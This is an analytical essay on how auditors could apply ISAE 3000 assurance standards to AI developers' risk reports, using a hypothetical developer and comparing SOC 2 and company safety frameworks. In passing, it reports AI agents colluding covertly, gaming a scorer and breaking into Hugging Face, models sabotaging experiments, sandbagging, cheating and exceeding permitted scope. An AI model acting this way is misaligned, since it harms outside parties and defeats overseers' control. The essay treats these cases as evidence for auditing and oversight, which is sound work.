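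A44 also allows an engagement to relate to only one part of a broader subject. In that case, it suggests that the practitioner consider whether information about that part is likely to meet the needs of the intended users as a group, and how the client will present and distribute it. In its example, a company wants assurance on several programmes with good environmental results. The practitioner might consider whether the company has more significant programmes with less favourable results that it is not reporting.

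A36 allows narrow reports and A44 cautions against some of them, because a client can use a narrow report either to avoid claiming more than it can measure or to hide bad news. A firm that relied on A36 alone could attest to Larkfield's best results and ignore everything else, but treating A44 as a ban on partial reports would leave A36 with almost no use. The two paragraphs are easier to reconcile if A36 is read as explaining when assurance on one part is possible, and A44 as helping the practitioner decide whether that part is an appropriate subject for these users.

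Larkfield's reason for omitting sabotage therefore matters. If its staff tried to test for sabotage and could not get consistent results, A36 fits well, and the firm could accept with a prominent statement of what the report does not cover. If Larkfield ran the tests, got alarming results and left them out, the case closely resembles the example in A44, and the firm would find it hard to justify accepting.

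The hardest case is a developer that never tested for sabotage. It has no bad results to hide, so the example in A44 does not quite fit. A firm that relied only on that example would treat this developer better than one that tested for sabotage and suppressed the findings, which would reward developers for not testing. But the advice in A44 to consider users' needs applies whether or not bad results exist. If the intended users are hospitals deciding whether to give the model control of their systems, a report on biological and cyber misuse alone probably won't meet their needs, even if Larkfield has acted honestly.

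The firm can also ask Larkfield what it knows, since staff may have seen the model interfere with experiments during ordinary work. Once the work is under way, ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to ask the client for a written statement that it has provided all the relevant information it is aware of. An engineer's incident notes could show that Larkfield knew about the sabotage and chose not to report it.

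Presentation could matter as much as the reason for the omission. A report that Larkfield sends to a cyber insurer, with the two threats in its title, is unlikely to mislead anyone, but an "independently assured" badge on Larkfield's website could mislead many people. Under A158, a practitioner does not use a symbol to report unless a written report is readily available with it, for example through a link. A link would help careful readers, but most visitors would probably see only the badge.

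### SOC 2 reports as an accepted narrow scope

Accountants already issue narrow reports that few people consider misleading. In a SOC 2 engagement, a practitioner reports on a service company's controls over its systems. The practitioner uses the Trust Services criteria, which fall into five categories, including security, availability and privacy. The accounting firm Crowe advises clients to choose the categories relevant to their customers and to weigh the value of each against the extra effort. A payroll company can therefore get a report that covers security and availability but gives no opinion on privacy.

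The rules are much less flexible within a category. Under the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), a practitioner may report on any category alone or in combination with others. But the criteria for a chosen category count as complete only if the engagement addresses all of them. The AICPA allows exceptions where a criterion does not apply to the service, but not merely because the client expects to fail it. For example, a company that does not collect personal information directly from people need not meet the privacy criterion on collecting it.

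The audit firm Schellman tells clients that every SOC 2 audit must include security, while the AICPA text allows a report on any single category. The difference is probably small in practice. The AICPA requires a set of common criteria for every category, and security needs no others, so a practitioner who reported only on availability would still have to apply all the criteria for a security report.

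The AICPA has since published a later edition, *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023). The points of focus describe important characteristics of each criterion. Colby (2023) explained in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the update did not change the criteria themselves.

A SOC 2 report also states precisely what it covers. The report on the travel company ATPI (2025) identifies its Travel Management Services Booking System, covers December 1, 2024 to February 28, 2025, and names the criteria ATPI used to describe the system. A customer who relied on a different ATPI system, or wanted to know about the following summer, could see that the report did not cover it.

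SOC 2 is therefore a good precedent for Larkfield's narrow claim, if Larkfield labels it just as clearly, but not for a broad claim based on a short list. A company that obtained a SOC 2 report on security and then announced that an auditor had found its systems "trustworthy" would make the same mistake Larkfield made with "no severe risk".

Larkfield would also have to do more than a SOC 2 client to make its omissions obvious. An AICPA committee chose the five SOC 2 categories after public comment, and a customer who knows the list can see at once which ones a report leaves out. Larkfield wrote its own list, so a reader who sees "biological and cyber misuse" may not realise that it could have included autonomous action and sabotage. A fair label would list those as threats that Larkfield did not test for. The rule against dropping criteria within a category would also be worth copying. If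 Larkfield chose to report on biological misuse, it should not be able to leave out the stages of weapon-making at which its model performed best.

### Assurance on part of a wider report

Now suppose Larkfield's report covers all four threats. The chapters on biological and cyber misuse contain test results, but those on autonomous action and sabotage contain only the judgment of Larkfield's staff that the danger is low, based on their experience using the model inside the company. Larkfield asks the firm for assurance on the first two chapters.

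Here the report may omit nothing important, so the firm has less reason to call the criteria incomplete. The firm's concern is that readers will assume it checked all four chapters. The relevant precondition is rational purpose. Under A56, the practitioner may consider whether the client is excluding parts of its report from the engagement, and why. A56 also mentions who chose the criteria, whether the report is likely to reach people other than its intended users, and whether the client means to use the practitioner's name inappropriately. An engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select the criteria, so Larkfield would have a weaker case for rational purpose if it had chosen everything itself.

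How strict A56 is remains debatable. Pieter Conradie of the University of Pretoria took a strict view in *The New Rational Purpose Requirement*, an article from Chartered Accountants Worldwide first published in 2019. Conradie wrote that under the earlier version of ISAE 3000, practitioners could let management set the scope of assurance on a sustainability report, as long as the assurance report described that scope explicitly. Many were uncomfortable with this but feared losing clients to less scrupulous competitors. Conradie read the revised standard as barring practitioners from accepting an engagement if they suspect that the scope excludes relevant information.

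That reading goes further than the text. A56 lists considerations that "may" be relevant, and the reason for an exclusion would hardly matter if every relevant exclusion were disqualifying. The IRBA's position, which is closer to the wording, is that a company may have good reasons for an exclusion, such as immature reporting systems, a lack of information, or internal assurance that already covers the topic. The practitioner must be satisfied with the reasons and conclude that the report as a whole does not mislead its users. The separate standard on greenhouse gas statements has its own rule on exclusions, but ISAE 3000 leaves the decision to professional judgment.

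Under the IRBA's approach, Larkfield might justify its request by showing that it is still developing a method for assessing sabotage. It might also show that a specialist evaluator is already examining the sabotage chapter, though this would extend the IRBA's example, which concerns internal assurance. Wanting to keep an auditor away from an embarrassing chapter would not be a good reason.

There is little evidence that the rational-purpose test leads firms to refuse work. Conradie noted that more than three years after the revised standard took effect, practitioners around the world had not changed their practices. Later comments from South Africa are more favourable. In IRBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2025), representatives of seven audit firms unanimously supported the guidance on rational purpose, because voluntary reporting lets companies pick and choose what to disclose and what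 to have assured. But the IRBA did not inspect any engagement files for this review, so it doesn't show whether firms turn clients away because of the test.

If the firm accepts Larkfield's request, it cannot ignore the other two chapters. They would probably count as "other information", which paragraph 62 requires the practitioner to read for material inconsistencies with the parts it has examined. If the sabotage chapter said that the model could not write working attack code, and the cyber tests showed that it could, the firm would have to raise this with Larkfield and take further action as appropriate. It would not have to test whether the sabotage chapter was correct.

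As a compromise, the firm could also propose separate conclusions at different levels of assurance, which A2 permits for different aspects of a report. Larkfield could seek reasonable assurance on biological and cyber misuse and limited assurance on the rest. This would work only if the criteria for autonomous action and sabotage were suitable, and staff impressions are not suitable criteria at either level.

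### Withheld evidence

In the last version, Larkfield claims that the model poses no severe risk from any of the four threats and asks for assurance on the whole claim. But the proposed contract bars the firm from seeing logs of the model's work inside the company. Larkfield's conclusions about autonomous action and sabotage depend on those logs.

Under paragraph 26, a practitioner must not accept an assurance engagement if the engaging party limits the scope of the work so severely that the practitioner expects to have to disclaim a conclusion (decline to give one). The only exception is when the law requires the practitioner to accept.

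The "limitation on the scope" in paragraph 26 refers to the practitioner's work, not the developer's, so the paragraph doesn't prohibit a narrow testing plan, although the phrase may suggest that it does. Larkfield could give the firm access to every file and laboratory and still never have tested for sabotage. Paragraph 26 would then give the firm no reason to refuse, and the firm would have to rely on completeness or one of the other preconditions.

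Paragraph 26 also has a high threshold. A restriction that affects only a small part of the claim may lead to a qualified conclusion, in which the practitioner supports the report "except for" the affected part. The practitioner disclaims only when the restriction's possible effects are both material and pervasive. Under A188, effects can be pervasive if they could represent a substantial proportion of the report. Larkfield's restriction affects two of the four threats and most of the evidence on them, so the firm would probably expect to disclaim and would have to refuse. If Larkfield withheld only the recipes used in a few biological tests, a qualified conclusion might be enough.

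The firm should first look for another way to get the evidence. Under A156, an inability to carry out one procedure is not a scope limitation if other procedures provide enough evidence. Larkfield might let a specialist with security clearance read hazardous test material on the firm's behalf, or let the firm observe new runs of the model on the company's systems. Interviews alone would be a poor substitute for the logs, because staff may not know what the model did when nobody was watching. The METR reviewers who worked only from Anthropic's internal report would have faced a similar difficulty in an attestation engagement, since a report alone cannot prove that its conclusions are correct.

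Paragraph 26 applies only to limits imposed by the engaging party. If a regulator hired the firm and Larkfield refused to hand over the logs, paragraph 24(b)(iv) would apply instead. It requires the firm to expect to be able to obtain the evidence it needs. Under A157, restrictions known before a limited assurance engagement are relevant to both that precondition and rational purpose.

Larkfield might also try to change its claim after work has begun. Suppose it does hand over the logs, and they show the model altering the results of safety experiments. Larkfield then asks the firm to report only on the biological and cyber tests. Paragraph 29 forbids the firm to agree to a change in the terms without reasonable justification. Under A59, a change in what users need or a misunderstanding about the engagement may justify one, but an unwelcome discovery doesn't fit either category. Even if the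 firm had a good reason to agree, it could not disregard what it had already seen in the logs.

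## When leaving out a major threat makes criteria incomplete

Suppose a developer claims that its model poses no severe risk, as Larkfield did at first, and its testing plan omits a major threat. An accounting firm could set out the case for refusing the engagement under ISAE 3000 in five premises:

1. The developer's risk report has intended users whom the firm can identify.
2. Those users will make decisions on the basis of the report.
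3. The omitted threat could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
4. Criteria that leave out such a threat are incomplete.
5. A practitioner may not accept an engagement with incomplete criteria if the client will not change them.

If all five are true, the firm must refuse unless the law requires it to accept. The last two come almost directly from the standard, so a developer that wants to resist will mostly dispute the first three.

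### Whether anyone relies on the report

The practitioner and the developer can agree on who the intended users are, but that agreement alone does not defeat the first premise. The IAASB defines intended users as those the practitioner *expects* will use the assurance report. Suppose a developer that has not tested for sabotage proposes an insurer with no interest in sabotage as the only user. If the developer also plans to send the report to hospitals and post it online, the practitioner cannot expect only the insurer to use it, even if the contract names only the insurer. Publication is common in this field. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

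The second premise is harder to establish, because many customers may choose a model for its price and performance without opening the risk report. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to influence purchasing, insurance and investment, and they cite a proposed underwriting standard that distinguishes audited from unaudited models. But this is largely a forecast, since they write that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist.

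A firm can often find out how users will rely on the report by asking them. Banks and regulators sometimes require an assurance report for a specific purpose, so the decision it will inform is already on record. In other cases, the firm could ask a few large customers what they would do with the report. The developer has little to gain by arguing that nobody will rely on it, because the firm would then have reason to doubt that the engagement has a rational purpose.

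### How the answer changes with the user

Take a plan that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks but not harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative.

A logistics company deciding whether to let the model run its warehouse software will probably worry most about an agent that deletes files or exceeds its permissions. Omitting autonomous action from the tests could therefore easily change its decision. The company may care little about biological weapons, because its staff will not ask the model for help with them. A plan that covered autonomous action but omitted biology might be complete for this customer, even though biological weapons could kill more people.

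Whether a missing threat makes the criteria incomplete for an insurer depends on the policy it is writing. An insurer that covers the developer's own liability needs to know about every threat that could lead to a claim, while one that covers the warehouse mainly needs to know what could go wrong there. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and those insurers would have little use for the report. The firm would have to read the policy terms before judging the threat list.

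The narrow plan could suit a regulator that has its own evidence on autonomous action and has asked only about the other threats. If the regulator has no such evidence and is deciding whether the developer may release the model, the omission matters a great deal. The firm should get the regulator's request in writing rather than rely on the developer's account of it.

Members of the public usually have no other source of information and no chance to negotiate the criteria. Their interests vary the most, so almost any severe threat could matter to some of them. Their decisions are harder to identify, but might include whether to use the product or support a new law. In practice, the firm would probably treat large customers, investors and civil society groups as the intended users, and a claim of "no severe risk" addressed to all of them would have to cover many threats.

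An omission may also matter to only one of several kinds of user. The IAASB's definition of completeness refers to the decisions of "the intended users", while its guidance on partial engagements refers to the needs of users "as a group". A developer could argue that a gap that matters only to hospitals does not matter to the group. The wording leaves room for this argument, but accepting it would let a developer hide a gap from the users most exposed to it by adding users who are not exposed. It seems better to treat the criteria as incomplete if the omission could affect the decisions of any substantial group the report is addressed to. The developer could then restrict the report to the other users.

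### Who decides that a threat is major

Under ISAE 3000, which does not use the term "major threat", the practitioner uses professional judgment to decide whether omitting a threat could affect users' decisions. A partner cannot refuse solely because they personally fear AI sabotage, but a developer's claim that the threat is fanciful does not settle the question either.

If a law or official code names the threat, the firm can rely on that. Otherwise, the best evidence is often the developer's own safety framework, which describes the severe risks the company tracks and how it will respond. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A developer that calls a threat potentially catastrophic in its own framework will struggle to argue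 that its customers would not care about it.

The frameworks are less useful for showing what *other* developers ought to test, because they differ. Even OpenAI has two lists. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs how the company handles the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets its legal duties. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May 2026, it said the first was still the foundation of its approach. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed the threats in the 2025 framework, which separates "tracked" categories with established safeguards from "research" categories that OpenAI understands less well.

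| Threat | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Not tracked | Named, but the tiers mainly describe biological and chemical threats |
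| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked | Three risk tiers |
| Manipulation of public opinion | No threshold | Not tracked | Named, without defined tiers |
| Sabotage or loss of control | A threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Research categories, such as autonomous replication | Three risk tiers, mostly exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold for automated research and development | Tracked, as AI self-improvement | Part of loss of control |

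The clearest disagreement is over cyberattacks. OpenAI has three tiers for them, and the highest covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A developer could cite Anthropic's policy to justify leaving out cyberattacks, or OpenAI's 2025 framework to justify leaving out manipulation.

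Neither citation should persuade a practitioner. Companies write these frameworks mainly to decide when they need stronger safeguards, not to tell a customer or insurer everything it needs to know. Anthropic states that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and that its usage policy and research on social effects deal with other concerns, so the missing threshold for cyberattacks does not mean that Anthropic ignores them. Anthropic also requires its risk reports to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. A list without reasons is hard to judge, so a practitioner could ask any developer for the same explanation.

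In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated company policies as a group against their own proposed list, using examples that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They rated information security as fully covered and the other three categories as only partly covered. The group rating doesn't show what each company leaves out, so a firm engaged by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would need to examine that company's current framework line by line.

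### An outside list of risks and a warning about narrow scopes

The four categories that Brundage and colleagues propose are:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud;
- unintended system behaviour, which includes accidents and loss of control;
- information security, such as the theft of a model or tampering with it;
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on AI or the facilitation of self-harm.

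The list is broader than any of the three frameworks in the table, especially in its last category. It leaves out gradual changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, on the ground that audits should focus on harm that can be linked directly to what a company does or fails to do. The authors checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. It covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is reasonable evidence that the list captures the kinds of harm already reported, but it could still miss a threat that has not yet caused an incident.

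A practitioner could use the list as a prompt, but it comes from a research paper and does not count as established criteria. Its authors acknowledge that someone could accept their approach to auditing but prefer a different scope.

Their warning about narrow scopes goes beyond the choice of threats. They describe an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor might examine the well-behaved public model and miss a riskier internal one, or test one configuration before the company gives the model new tools. Combining components can also create dangers that none of them poses separately. A company can also secure its public product while leaving the model's underlying files exposed to theft.

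A plan can name every important threat and still be incomplete. For example, a developer might test only its public chatbot for sabotage, even though the model that helps run its research has wider access to the company's systems. The report would then leave out something that could well affect a regulator's decision.

Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on particular domains, provided that the field as a whole covers the rest. A developer could use this position to defend a narrow claim if another evaluator was examining the other threats and users could see the results. The position would not support a broad claim based on one narrow audit.

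### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in makes it much harder for a developer to argue that autonomous action is too speculative to affect an ordinary customer's decision.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared system for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They joined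 even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The incident began during a cyber evaluation. A test plan that covered cyberattacks but not autonomous action would have measured how well the agents could exploit software flaws, but might not have measured whether they would do so against an outside company without permission. A customer would want to know that before giving an agent access to its systems. A cyber test is therefore a poor substitute for a test of autonomous action, even though both involve hacking.

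After the incident, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to the incident and partly to early evidence about the cyber skills of a forthcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it needed to go beyond its current Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is not an intended user in the sense of ISAE 3000, but the kind of evidence that made the developer slow its own work could reasonably affect a hospital's decision to buy.

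The intrusion was not the only sign of trouble. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour among the company's measures for models it deploys internally. A developer would now find it hard to claim that nobody in the industry tests for such behaviour.

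METR's investigation was limited because OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, although they considered those agents often unreliable. The intrusion began in a research environment, so it does not prove that agents in a customer's office would do the same. But the third premise requires only that information about autonomous action could reasonably be expected to affect a decision. After July 2026, it clearly could for any customer that lets agents work without close supervision.

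### Relevance and neutrality

If completeness already covers the omission, relevance adds little. Results on biological weapons can help a regulator make a decision even if the report omits sabotage, so a short list of threats can be relevant but incomplete. Relevance is more useful against a developer that pads its report with unnecessary tests.

Neutrality adds more because it covers bias in which threats are included, as well as the importance of those left out. Suppose a developer tests for eight moderately important threats and reports only the five on which its model did well. Each omission alone might be too minor to change a customer's decision, yet the report as a whole would make the model look safer than it is. The firm could object to the bias without showing that any one of the missing threats was major.

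A developer could produce a biased list of threats without intending to, by choosing those with the most convenient tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily, and often unintentionally, make a similar mistake by examining what is easiest to see instead of what matters most for risk. To check for this bias, the firm could compare the plan with earlier plans and ask why any threat was dropped, especially if the last results were poor.

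### From omission to refusal

The fourth premise follows from the definition of completeness, but a developer has two possible replies.

Completeness does not require a developer to cover every possible threat. If it did, no list could pass, because an AI system can cause harm in countless ways and nearly any of them might matter to somebody. A bank, for example, does not need to test for every conceivable accident before using a model to sort its mail.

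The other reply, that disclosure fixes the omission, holds only if the developer also narrows its claim. A plain statement that nobody tested for sabotage does give users a fact they need. But if the report still concludes that the model poses no severe risk, the disclosure undermines that conclusion by showing that the developer ruled out sabotage without testing for it, and the firm would be adding its credibility to an untested claim.

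The fifth premise is a strict rule that can stop the firm from giving assurance on a claim that depends on sabotage being unlikely when nobody has checked. But it cannot make a developer test for sabotage, because the developer may avoid a refusal by withdrawing the broad claim.

### Threats that experts dispute

Manipulation is one disputed threat. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracked a capability only if the danger was plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, and it did not track manipulation. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes to the framework divided AI safety and security experts. A year later, OpenAI named harmful manipulation in its governance framework but called its approach exploratory. It argued that monitoring after release often deals with influence operations better than testing before release.

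The firm does not have to decide which experts are right. An election authority choosing whether to allow an AI service for voters would want to know about manipulation even if half the experts thought the danger was exaggerated. A broad claim that ignored manipulation would therefore rest on incomplete criteria, and the firm should refuse. It could probably accept if the user were the logistics company. It should not refuse merely because one researcher has proposed a threat that few others find credible, since that would be unlikely to change a reasonable user's decision.

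Of OpenAI's five tests, measurability fits least well with completeness. A threat that is hard to measure may still matter a great deal to users, so that difficulty alone cannot justify leaving it out of a broad claim. The report could include the developer's reasons for thinking the risk is low and describe the monitoring it relies on, if the firm can find suitable criteria for judging both.

### Evidence that the model is far from the capability

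A developer might leave out a test because it has good evidence that the model could not carry out the threat. For example, a model that cannot work on a task for more than a few minutes is unlikely to carry out a long sabotage campaign. Under Anthropic's policy, the case for safety may rely heavily on such limits in the model's abilities when sabotage first becomes plausible.

If the developer puts that evidence in its report, it has not omitted the threat. The firm can judge whether the evidence is good enough and should usually accept the engagement. If the developer only reassures the firm in private, users still lack the information, so the criteria remain incomplete.

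The evidence also has to be recent and leave a wide margin. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In August, OpenAI cited expert assessments and results from the previous few days when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may reveal more. A developer that relied on six-month-old results from an earlier model would not have shown that its new model was far from the capability.

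### Secret government tests

OpenAI's governance framework notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Suppose a developer therefore leaves nuclear weapons out of its plan and tells the firm that a government laboratory has tested the model in secret.

If that government is the only intended user, the omission may do no harm, because it already has the results. A secret test is of little use to an insurer or the public, because they do not know whether the model passed. The developer may not know either. If the report is meant for such users, the firm should refuse a broad claim unless the government allows the developer to publish at least a summary of the result and lets someone on the firm's team with the right clearance check it. Otherwise the developer should exclude nuclear weapons from the claim and say so prominently. It could mention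 that a government had run tests, but should not imply that the results were favourable.

### A threat tested but left out of the claim

A developer may test for a threat and then omit both the threat and the results. Hiding bad results is hard to defend even when the claim is narrow. If the developer still claims there is no severe risk, the verifier has a stronger reason to refuse than in any of the other hard cases, because the omitted results are directly relevant to the claim.

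The case is less clear when the omitted results are good. Leaving them out could affect a decision, since a cautious customer might have bought the model after seeing them, but it does not make the model look safer than it is. The firm should ask why the developer left them out. If the developer fears that the details would help someone build a weapon, it could report the result without the method. If it refuses to do even that, the firm should suspect that the results were less favourable than the developer suggests.

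### Threats that nobody could have foreseen

The suitability test covers only omissions that a reasonable practitioner could notice when judging the criteria. A wholly new danger that appears after the verifier has issued its report does not show that the verifier should have refused the narrow scope. OpenAI similarly limits its governance framework to "foreseeable and material risks", such as a model contributing materially to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

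Whether leaving out a threat makes criteria incomplete depends largely on how specifically the firm has to foresee it. In May 2026, OpenAI's governance framework already named loss of control, including autonomous conduct that would amount to theft or extortion if a human did it, so an auditor could have known that a plan left out autonomous action. But few auditors would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise an attack through a system for installing software. A plan accepted in June 2026 that tested agents only one at a time might have been complete by that month's standards.

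The same plan would be hard to defend now. When an engagement recurs, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to assess whether circumstances call for new terms. A firm returning to that developer after July would have to ask whether the developer's agents could cooperate in ways that a test of a single agent would miss.

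## Threats that cannot yet be measured consistently

Larkfield's criteria are incomplete without sabotage. Suppose it adds sabotage to its list of threats so that it can keep its claim that the model poses no severe risk. The criteria now look complete, but Larkfield has no settled test for sabotage, so it tells its staff to "assess the likelihood using all available evidence". Two teams could follow that instruction carefully and reach opposite conclusions. Reliable criteria give different practitioners reasonably consistent results, so Larkfield's criteria are now unreliable.

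Because ISAE 3000 requires both qualities, Larkfield must find a consistent way to measure sabotage or change its claim. How hard this is to measure depends on why results vary. Some variation comes from choices the criteria could specify in advance, but for some threats experts disagree about what the evidence means.

### Fixing the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI system must work out the rules and goal for itself. It shows how far a score can depend on the software around the model, though it doesn't test for danger. In the standard setup, every model gets the same basic software and keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the adapted setup, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses its developer's method of condensing long sessions.

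| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the others, along with a score of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. Claude scored higher on that setup than GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to reach 100% on the adapted setup.

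The score also depends on reasoning effort. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so a verifier could not assume that more effort always produces a higher score. On the adapted setup, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

ARC-AGI-3 could still be reliable in the accountants' sense, since two firms using the same setup and effort level might well get similar scores. But "the model must score below 80%" would be an unreliable criterion on its own, because GPT-6.2 Astra would pass on one setup and fail on the other. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results, and a developer's criteria could require the same.

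Developers also care which figure people see. OpenAI reported the 99.9% score on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It had made a reasonable argument for the adapted setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, the weaker setup gives the more reassuring score. Criteria for such a test should therefore name a setup at least as strong as the one customers or attackers are likely to have.

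### Allowing for error

If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED). If the danger threshold were 85%, the score would be below it, but the interval would include it.

The margins are much wider for some measures of what AI agents can do. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a developer had set its danger threshold at 24 hours, a firm that used the central estimate would find the model well below it, but a firm that asked whether the data ruled out 24 hours would find that they did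 not.

But a wide margin of error does not by itself make criteria unreliable, because criteria are reliable if different practitioners reach the same conclusion when they apply them, even when the measurement is imprecise. If the criteria treated the threshold as reached unless the whole interval lay below it, both firms would give the same answer. That rule would sometimes label a harmless model as dangerous, but it would also give the developer a reason to pay for better tests.

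Better tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that 50 new 32-hour tasks, each attempted by two people, would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost over $1 million before anyone tests a model.

A confidence interval also depends on assumptions that the criteria would have to settle. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the rate at which they double changed by less than 10% in every variation. A developer could therefore get more consistent results for a claim about the trend than for a claim about one model, though a customer usually needs to know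 about the one model.

It is also hard to say what a given increase in the score means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark data can show which model is better but not how much better. A practitioner could still use a ranking if the criterion were that the new model scored no higher than an older one. Different firms could apply that criterion consistently, but it would reassure users only if they already had good evidence about the older model.

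### Finding the limit of a model's abilities

A risk report has to cover what a skilled user could get a model to do, so testers try to draw out the model's best performance through better instructions, extra training and added tools. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), how fully tests can do this is an open scientific question. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the institute had "a long way to go" before it could claim to be near the limit that a well-motivated attacker could reach. It also says that experts who attack a model by hand usually test each scenario only once. A single attempt doesn't show how much the result would vary if the test were repeated.

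Fixing everything in advance would make results more consistent but could make all of them too low. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends the same scoring for every model but allows instructions to vary when the aim is to find a model's best performance. Instructions that suit one model may suit another badly. The guide also recommends that evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Larkfield's criteria could require those records and set a minimum effort, so that a second firm could check whether the testers had tried hard enough.

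A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it did so every time, every firm would get the same reassuring result, so the criteria would be reliable in the accountants' sense even though the result was misleading. A firm would have to object to the criteria's relevance instead. One way to look for this problem is to have an AI review the model's reasoning. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), such a review of GPT-5 helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and also found many cases of cheating. METR expected to need considerable further work to extend the approach to more capable models.

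Testers can measure parts of the threat from autonomous action. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is useful evidence, but even a score of zero has a margin of error. No failures in 100 independent cases, for example, would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. A customer would also need to know how closely the test resembled its own use of the model.

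There is less shared guidance on tests of this kind. The International Network's guide covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which a verifier would need to assess the risk of sabotage. It also excludes tests of AI agents, though the Network refers readers to other guidance on those and says many of the guide's practices still apply.

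### Evidence that experts cannot agree how to read

METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This question bears on the threat of AI improving itself faster than people can control. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

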